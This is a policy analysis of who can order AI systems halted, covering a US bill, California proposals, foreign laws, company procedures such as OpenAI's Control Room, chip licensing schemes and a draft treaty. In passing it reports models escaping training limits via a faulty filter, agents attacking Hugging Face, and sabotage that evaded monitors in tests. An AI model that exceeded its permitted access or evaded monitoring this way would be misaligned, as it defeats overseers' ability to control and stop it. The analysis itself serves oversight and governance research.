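Later review does not delay a halt, because the system is already off. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of its issue. If a request for reconsideration suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running for up to five days by filing one, compared with the half-hour that two extra consents would add.

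A mistaken halt lasts longer when the order is reviewed only after it takes effect. A company at the bill's revenue threshold would lose nearly $7 million in sales over those five days. The Secretary who issued the mistaken order would also decide the request for reconsideration, perhaps on the same evidence, so the appeals court would be the first independent check.

The bill has no rule on whether the court could suspend an order before reaching a decision. American appeals courts can generally do so, which would let judges restart a system that the Secretary wanted to keep off. The bill also doesn't set an expiration date for an order or specify who must approve a restart.

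### California's proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI shutdowns, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to promptly shut down all such models under their control, including training runs and modified copies. Operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar ability.

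Under SB 1047, as Perez describes it, the developer would have decided when to shut down its model. It would have had to set out the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether stopping could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would have made halts easier to carry out, but a developer that didn't want to stop could have kept its model running.

Two years later, in September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order asking a group of experts, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure that dangerous models were shut down before causing more harm. According to the Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for shutting down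 their own models.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. California could therefore act before an incident, while the federal bill requires one to have occurred. California would probably miss fewer necessary shutdowns but order more unnecessary ones, because officials would sometimes predict incidents that were not going to happen.

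A Californian order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the threat had passed. Identifying that measure could take longer than deciding to act. If the law allowed it, officials could avoid this delay by briefly stopping the whole system and then narrowing the order.

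CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power to order a halt as applying when a company refuses to contain its system. If the state had to wait for a refusal, a company could delay a halt by promising to act and then doing little. A short deadline would prevent this. The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which could speed up a halt far more than removing a required signature would.

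California officials did not yet have any of these powers when Newsom released the recommendations. CalMatters reports that legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) says that Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

A separate proposed ballot measure would create a safety commission of seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. Its speed would depend on its voting rule. With the response times used earlier, and if every member favoured a halt, approval would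 take about 15 minutes on average if any four votes were enough, and 52 minutes if all seven were required.

California's legislature also considered, but did not enact, the PAUSE Act, which proposed an automatic halt for companion chatbots with human approval for the restart. If a user showed signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Nobody would have had to agree to the halt, but the user could have been left without a reply while waiting for the moderator.

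### Powers already on the books

Several governments have passed laws on halting AI systems or services. The table gives the main provisions, largely as Perez describes them.

| Provision | Who may stop the system or order a stop | Trigger | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system for the business that uses it | That person's judgement | Reaching a safe state |
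| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The business, which must suspend its own use | It has reason to think the system presents a risk | Its own doubts about the risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | A risky system breaks the Act's rules | An evaluation, then up to 15 working days for the company to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | The Commission considers it necessary | The company must carry out the decision |
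| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The recipient may refuse for good cause |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer or provider, or a state agency | A serious incident | The agency must consider a halt necessary |
| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI services | The provider or the regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations | Regulators order the whole service to stop only after the provider refuses to make corrections |

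As Perez describes these laws, no public authority has to wait for another's consent. The delays come mostly from investigations, time limits for compliance and companies that can refuse.

In the EU, the person who can stop a high-risk AI system fastest works for the business that uses it. Such a system, for example one that screens job applicants, must have a stop button or similar control, but no public official has the right to press it. If the business suspects a risk, it must suspend its own use and inform the authorities, but this suspension doesn't stop anyone else's use. These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

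National authorities have broader powers under Article 79, but they must evaluate a system before they can order a company to withdraw it. They can then set a deadline shorter than the 15-working-day maximum. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Challenging a Commission decision in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend it, though the court can order a suspension.

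Under the EU's rules, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system it bought from someone else takes on the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the underlying model. Perez warns that the duty to stop the system can then fall on a company that is less able to do so.

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown without the other agencies' agreement. This is close to a 1-of-*n* rule. Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency because no institution is in charge. The agencies could face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each waits for another to act, but naming one of them to lead would reduce that risk without removing the others' power to request a shutdown.

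A more serious weakness is that nobody has to build a mechanism for the shutdown that the agencies can request. The science minister can only recommend building one. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system. A state agency can order a suspension without waiting to see whether they act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authority can act on a risk of serious harm before any incident occurs. These rules avoid the delay that would arise in California if the state had to wait for a company to refuse.

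### Forty instruments, seven binding rules

Perez searched forty AI laws, standards, agreements and company policies for rules about stopping AI systems. He found binding ones in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Six of these allow a public authority to order some kind of halt. The Californian law instead requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

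Only three of the seven, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. The others provide for suspending a service or ending a particular use of it. None covers the servers that agents run on, the chips or the power supply. Perez also found no binding AI statute in Britain, Canada, Australia or India as of July 2026.

The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding rules are among laws. The forty include international agreements, technical standards and company policies, as well as thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, each counted separately. If the chatbot statutes count as one and the other three groups are excluded, seven of the remaining sixteen have binding rules.

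Perez also leaves out laws on other subjects that governments can use to stop an AI system. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle that is unsafe to operate. The order to Anthropic rested on export controls, which are not AI law either. Governments may therefore have more power to stop AI systems than the survey suggests, but during an emergency an official would have to work out which older law applied.

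### The dispute over government authority

Newsom defends giving the government the power to order a halt, comparing self-regulation by AI companies to a fox guarding a henhouse. Anthropic disputed the June order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In a statement that Perez quotes, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

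None of these conditions requires a hearing before a halt. An official could order one at once, publish the reasons within a day or two and let an independent body examine the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would meet the conditions only in part. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the determination behind each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also doesn't require the Secretary to show the company the evidence or to obtain a written technical finding.

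Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who could order a shutdown more clearly than when they could do so. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a covered system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An assistant that misunderstands a request and books the wrong flight might fit that definition. The proportionality requirement would rule out shutting down the whole model over such a mistake, but an official would still have wide discretion.

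Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that three members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would allow the government to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The article argues that this standard, like California's "emergency", calls for judgement and can't simply be measured. A precise list of triggers would be quicker to apply to the events on it, but it could leave officials powerless against a danger nobody had foreseen.

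Officials also need trustworthy evidence to decide whether a trigger has been met. California's experts want independent auditors to test models, but Rif Saurous, of the auditing group METR, told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. The experts therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. An official with sole power to halt a system could still act too late if the auditors played down the danger.

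An official could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised the government. Requiring a second official's consent would make this harder, but it would add the delay and the missed stops calculated above. It might help little if both officials served the same president.

Governments can already pressure AI companies without a dedicated law. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request in the summer of 2026, under protest and though no law required it to. A statute could make such interventions more open by setting conditions and letting companies challenge them in court. But the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so officials who found its conditions inconvenient could still stop a model as they did in June.

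## Who can halt a model inside an AI company?

The company running a model will usually learn of a danger before the officials who could order a halt, so in most emergencies the company makes the first decision about whether to stop the model. The large AI laboratories have published rules for deciding whether to release a new model, but much less about who may stop one that customers are already using.

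### Withholding a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, divides the decision among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The advisers can't stop a launch by themselves, because management can overrule them.

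The committee has more power. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay a release over safety concerns. A year later, Delaware's attorney general secured firmer commitments before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says these commitments let the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release.

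The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but not on the board of the company that sells its products. The committee has four members, according to Fortune (2025). The Delaware commitments don't specify how many of them must agree to a halt. If a halt requires three of the four votes, any two members can block it.

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company "may" review these decisions with the advisory group, under the committee's oversight. A model therefore stays at its current stage until someone, not necessarily a committee member, approves the next one.

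Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made some launches depend on approval. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, before going ahead, but they did not need the consent of either. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. To force a halt, the trustees would have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive, which is far too slow for an emergency.

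Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, a model that had reached a critical capability level could not go on general release until a corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, had accepted its safety case, so inaction by that body would also block the release.

OpenAI withheld the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News attributes the decision to the company, so the article isn't evidence that the committee has ever used its power.

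### Stopping a model that is already running

Perez found that none of the forty laws, standards and policies he examined fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. None of the binding rules he found was a company policy.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, staff assess the severity of an incident and notify the appropriate teams, and response teams "take action to mitigate and contain" it if necessary. The framework doesn't name anyone who may order a running model shut down or anyone who must agree, though OpenAI's separate incident response plan may. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised emergency procedures for restricting access to a released model but left the details to internal documents. Outsiders therefore can't check whether staff at either company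 know whom to call.

In *Deployment corrections*, an early account of how to plan for halting a model, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advised companies to decide in advance who had authority to act and what would trigger a response. A company could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. In one scenario, criminals are misusing a model, and a security manager takes the case to the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting. The company then limits requests from everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. A partial halt like this does less harm than a full shutdown if the alarm is false, so the people deciding can act on weaker evidence.

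O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models that customers use through a company's servers. But in 2026, OpenAI's best-documented emergencies began during training and testing, and its most detailed rules for halting now cover research.

OpenAI has also built a monitor for long-running tasks that can pause a user's session without anyone's consent. The user can then review what happened and resume the session if the monitor was wrong. That makes sense when the main risk is to the user's own files. But if the agent might harm someone else, the restart decision still belongs to the user, who wants the task finished.

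### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a stricter procedure for its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which AI monitors examine what other models are doing. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

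In a letter to members of Congress on 2 September, OpenAI promised "tiered responses for misalignment", with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the eventual goal (quoted in Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). Goryachev presents the 30 minutes as time for a person to decide what happens next, but does not mention that, under the company's August rule, uncertainty should lead to a pause by default. If all three teams must agree that an alarm is false, any one of them can cause a pause by remaining unconvinced. But someone still has to carry out the pause, so the activity could continue if nobody answered the page.

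An invented example shows how the rule affects errors. Suppose the monitors raise 100 serious alarms, of which 10 are real and 90 are false. Within 30 minutes, responders confirm five of the real alarms, wrongly dismiss one and can't decide about four. They correctly dismiss 60 of the false alarms, wrongly confirm two and can't decide about 28.

| Rule | Missed stops | False stops | Wait for people to decide |
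|---|---|---|---|
| Halt only if people confirm the danger | 5 | 2 | up to 30 minutes |
| Halt unless people show that the alarm is false | 1 | 30 | up to 30 minutes |
| Halt automatically at every serious alarm | 0 | 90 | none |

OpenAI's present rule is the middle one. Automatic shutdown prevents one more missed stop than this rule does, but causes 60 more false stops. Without harm from delay, automatic shutdown would be worthwhile only if a missed stop was more than 60 times as harmful as a false one. But delay can do a lot of harm. Damage that doubles every 20 minutes grows 2.8-fold in half an hour.

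An automatic halt may lose some of its benefit at the restart, because the responders who would have dismissed a real alarm might look at the same evidence and let the system run again. The halt would then only delay the harm, unless restarting required stronger evidence or approval from different people.

An automatic switch also can't react to what the monitor misses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, the monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't give the failure rate in ordinary use, but they show why staff need a way to order a halt when no alarm has sounded.

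### A run that should have stopped

In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty internet filter to reach an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, until someone stopped it manually, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

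NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that an expected automatic stop never happened, which caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The reports don't mention anyone refusing consent. Staff apparently didn't know what was supposed to happen when the automatic stop failed. Goryachev advises companies to record who may stop an agent outside business hours and when they last tested the full procedure. Such a test might have revealed the problem before September.

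In September, about nine-tenths of the time between the breach and the halt came after the alert, whereas in July almost all of it came before. As detection improves, confusion about who should act accounts for a larger share of the delay. Applying the 30-minute limit would have ended the September run within about 45 minutes of the breach.

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central switch for its research. Every research job has an identity number, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still permits the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to end a job. Either can do this alone, so a monitoring system can halt a job without the human decision that OpenAI's letter described.

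Within 35 seconds of the order, the job can get no more output from any model. The delay exists because the software stores each permission for up to 35 seconds before requesting it again, which makes Control Room a form of renewable authorisation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room fails, all requests are refused. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this default already applied to research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. An attacker who disabled the service could stop OpenAI's research but could not use the outage to keep a dangerous job running.

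A job's own code may keep running after Control Room cuts the job off from the models, and the switch can't remove programs that agents have already left on other companies' computers. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system or how many of the halts were false. Control Room covers only research, and Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down released models.

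Most of the delay in halting a model now comes before anyone triggers the shutdown. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. The company also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, and people then have 30 minutes to verify it. If OpenAI only just met each target, a halt would take about an hour and a half. Removing human verification would cut this to an hour.

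That would have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today. Even with half an hour for verification, staff would have had over a day to spare. But OpenAI ran the replay on an attack it already understood. In June, its on-call staff traced an alert to an authorised cybersecurity test and advised against stopping the test. Under the new rule, they might have dismissed a similar alert as a false alarm.

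### When the company pays for the halt

O'Brien and colleagues warned that a company might hesitate to restrict a model because doing so could damage its reputation and finances, create legal risks and help its competitors. This problem doesn't depend on how many people must agree to the restriction.

Suppose a halt would cost a company $1 million, while letting a dangerous system run would do $100 million of damage. Counting everyone's losses, the halt is worthwhile once the chance of real danger exceeds 1%. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, it is financially better off waiting until the chance exceeds 10%. If new evidence doubles the odds of danger every ten minutes, the company will order the halt about 35 minutes late, even if one well-informed person makes the decision. Making the company liable for more of the damage would shorten this delay.

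Companies have nevertheless halted some work despite the expense and delay. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays", and its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also paused some training for two weeks in the summer. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued, and the pause followed a widely reported attack. The pause is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to an ambiguous alert that nobody outside knew about. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier in one respect than withdrawing a model in use, because no customer depended on it yet.

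OpenAI's published rules also give the strongest halting powers to different people depending on what is being halted. Kolter's committee is the furthest from the company's profits, but its stated power is to halt releases. Researchers and monitors can stop research jobs. The rules don't specify who can overrule a chief executive who is reluctant to halt a model already earning money from the public, when the temptation to delay is greatest.

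O'Brien and colleagues feared that a company which withdrew a model for safety would fall behind its rivals, and they called for cooperation across the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints for AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. However, a company that cut off its customers in an emergency would still bear the immediate losses alone.

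### Evaluators and auditors

Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement. According to Perez, these proposals concern the pace of development and don't specify when a system that is already running should be stopped. Perez doesn't mention any power for the evaluators to order a halt.

An evaluator who can only report may still make a halt faster. She might notice a danger that staff had overlooked, or make it harder for a manager to claim that nobody had given a warning. But managers who would lose money from a halt can delay her warning if it has to go through them. To avoid that delay, she would need to report directly to someone with the authority to stop the system, or have that authority herself.

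On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so it can't by itself give the auditor or the committee binding power to halt a model. A company's own rules could give a board committee that power, as OpenAI's did over releases. An auditor would need a contract or a law requiring the company to stop when told to.

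## Could several states share one off switch?

A national law can require a company to stop its AI system when an auditor says so, but that isn't enough if the system is running in another country, or if two rival countries are each afraid to stop first. Some researchers have therefore proposed an off switch that several states would build and control together.

### What the switch would consist of

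The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term *Off Switch* for all the equipment, laws and institutions that an authority would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide, possibly for decades. The switch could have several levels, so the authority could, for example, stop the training of AI systems but not their use, or stop everything briefly. Barnett and Scher argue that even governments that doubt the risk of extinction should want the option, because it would also help against terrorists who misuse AI.

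Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as authorities that could decide to use the off switch, but they leave open who should be in charge. Their other open questions include how orders would reach the people who carry them out, and how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed dangers. They also ask how to stop someone from seizing the switch, or a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other AI systems.

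In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and a colleague list 35 measures that could contribute to a halt. They rate 15 as free of technical obstacles, including inspections of data centres and tracking of chip shipments. Another 12 need significant work. The other eight, including mechanisms inside chips that would restrict how people use the chips, lack even a working prototype.

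Barnett and his colleagues add a shorter list of emergency measures. Investigators would need ways to find the computers running a rogue AI, for instance from its internet address. Cloud companies, payment services and online job sites could check that their customers are real people, which would make it harder for the AI to acquire money and computing power. Stock markets and power grids could have automatic circuit breakers to contain the damage. If the AI had spread to personal computers, the remaining options might include shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The researchers aren't sure a shutdown would be feasible even then.

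### A chip that needs permission to run

Advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so many proposals for shared control start with the chips. Axios reports that *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed an "operating license" under which AI chips would not run without valid authorisation.

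Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a detailed design for this kind of renewable authorisation. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, so it can't do any useful work.
2. The chip generates a long random number, and its owner sends that number to whoever authorises its use.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The result is a licence.
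4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the allowance goes up by a fixed amount.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

The random number changes with each request, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The public key can verify a signature but can't create one, so a thief who takes the chip apart won't find a key that can forge licences. Petrie would put thousands of copies of this circuit in each chip, each controlling a small but essential operation. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. Even 10,000 copies would take up only about 0.5% of the chip's area.

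Petrie chose a licence that expires because an order to stop might never arrive. An owner who wants to keep a chip running can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio signals. With expiring licences, a chip cut off this way can't receive a new licence, so it stops when its current one expires.

This design may be slow in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips, whereas OpenAI's Control Room takes effect within 35 seconds. Each licence also allows a set number of operations rather than hours, so one meant for a day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of that speed. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Someone who can briefly cut the electricity can stop the chip immediately, and the owner then needs a new licence to restart it.

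Petrie and three colleagues have also proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. A secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case would check whether an AI chip's activity followed agreed rules. It could, for example, block a large training run while still letting the chip handle customer queries.

Little of this hardware was ready in 2026. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical. Cloud companies can already cut off customers, but those customers can move to a provider in another country or use their own chips. Axios reported in September that versions of the technology CNAS proposed existed but needed protection against sophisticated tampering.

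Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the CNAS report's estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls able to withstand covert attacks by a capable state. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate. Companies would then have to make new chips or modify old ones, which could take another one to four years. Until then, countries that wanted to control each other's AI chips would have to rely largely on inspectors in data centres.

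### Three states and three signatures

Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, though he mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities. He suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that a thief with one party's key can't issue them. The number of signatures required also determines who can stop the chips.

Suppose the United States, China and India share control of a group of data centres. If every licence needs all three signatures, India can halt the data centres alone by refusing to sign the next licence. But if a stop order needs all three signatures, India can block the shutdown.

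The two arrangements also differ in speed. In this example, each government keeps signing licences until it decides that the chips should stop. That decision takes six hours on average, with response times distributed as in the earlier examples. The times are averages and assume that all three governments eventually want a halt.

| Rule | What one country can do alone | Time to stop with daily licences | Time to stop with hourly licences |
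|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign each licence | stop the chips | 14 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Any two must sign each licence | neither stop the chips nor prevent a halt | 17 hours | 5.5 hours |
| All three must sign a stop order | prevent a halt | 11 hours | 11 hours |

If the countries agree, a unanimous stop order is slightly faster than letting a daily licence expire. The first government to decide takes only two hours on average, but the current licence then has an average of 12 hours left. The licence is a better safeguard when the countries disagree, because a single refusal blocks the stop order indefinitely. Hourly licences would stop the chips sooner, but any communications failure lasting more than an hour could stop them too.

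Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental halts more likely. If each country independently fails to sign on one day in a thousand, because of a technical fault or an unrelated quarrel, the chips will stop about once a year, compared with about once every 900 years if any two signatures are enough.

Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping backups in several places. If all three signatures are required, destroying every copy of one country's keys would have the same effect. A country could therefore destroy its own keys deliberately to disable the chips permanently, rather than just pause them. Giving another country a backup would prevent this, but would also let the country holding the backup sign in the first country's place.

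A halt need not affect every chip. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches to limit the damage from a theft. If each data centre had its own set of keys, India could refuse to license the data centre running a dangerous system and continue to license the others.

### The rules in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would ban the largest AI training runs. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would initially form an Executive Council, and a technical body would handle inspections and other daily work. The number of consents required would depend on the decision.

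| Decision | Who decides | What one Council member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start a medium-sized training run | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve in writing | prevent the run |
| Pause a monitored run because of worrying behaviour | the technical body | veto the pause |
| Tighten some limits urgently | the head of the technical body, for 30 days | prevent an extension |
| Disable chips remotely | the Council, by consensus | keep the chips running |
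| Inspect a suspected secret site | the Council, by consensus | prevent the inspection |
| Use sabotage or force as a last resort | any country in the treaty, with the Council reviewing the action afterwards | act alone |

The draft makes it easier for one Council member to prevent a training run than to stop it later. If the technical body found a dangerous ability in an American model halfway through training, it could order a pause, but the United States could veto that order. The draft doesn't specify whether the run would stay paused while the United States decided whether to use its veto. One solution would be for the inspectors' approval to expire every day, so that either country could stop a run by declining to renew it.

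Inspections have a similar weakness. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, inspectors could use the treaty's right to enter within 24 hours only if China, as a Council member, agreed. A country outside the Council could not block an inspection in this way. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely on their own intelligence services as well.

When a country can't get consent, the treaty would let it act alone if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. Its options would include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues include this power as a deterrent. It would let one country halt another's AI without permission, but a government might hesitate much longer to bomb a data centre than to refuse to sign a licence.

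Scher and colleagues mention two gentler options in their notes on countries that leave the treaty. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut off the other's chips, or new chips could need continuing approval from several countries. They left both out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum. The second option seems better for emergencies, since a country that refused approval by mistake could grant it the next day.

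A different proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), relies on countries threatening to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. Each country would in effect claim the power to halt the others' projects on its own. Barnett and Scher object that this works only if countries can see what their rivals are doing and disrupt it quickly enough, and that an attack could escalate into a war.

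The draft treaty would also not cover some emergencies. Its explicit power to order a pause applies to training runs, not to models already in use. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they want to prevent dangerous systems from being built, and they say controlling the use of finished models would require more invasive measures. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so a pause on training would not have stopped them.

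### How a veto works at the Security Council

In the UN Security Council, one of the authorities that Barnett and Scher suggest, most decisions need nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto one by voting against it. The UN Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement.

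On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw. Eleven of the 15 members voted for the resolution and three abstained. The General Assembly made the same demand the following week by 141 votes to five, but could not enforce it. If the Security Council controlled an AI off switch and needed a resolution to use it, a permanent member could likewise block the shutdown of a dangerous system on its own territory, and the other 14 members could not shorten the delay by preparing in advance.

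A veto can also end an arrangement that lapses unless it is renewed. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a one-year extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, so the group disbanded. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date, and any permanent member could have blocked a resolution to lift them.

The Council once used this effect deliberately. When it lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it arranged for them to return 30 days after any country in the agreement complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. An AI licence that needed every permanent member's signature would work much the same way.

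Russia and China refused to recognise the return of the sanctions, which shows a limit of legal defaults. Sanctions work only if governments enforce them, but a secure chip without a licence would stop working even if its owner rejected the decision. Chip controls could therefore be more reliable than a resolution, but powerful countries would probably be less willing to accept them.

The comparison with the Security Council may be too pessimistic if an AI system threatens everyone. A government that has lost control of an AI on its own territory has good reason to agree to a halt. It is more likely to veto it if it believes that it still controls the system, or that its rivals are exaggerating the danger to gain an advantage.

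### Whether states would join

The arguments against a veto over halting depend on the assumption that states will build the switch whatever its rules are. In section 7.4 of ARCHES, Critch and Krueger warn that disputes over representation could stop people from ever building a system to protect humanity. States could have such disputes over which countries hold keys to an off switch, how many must sign, and whether a country with many data centres should count for more than one with few.

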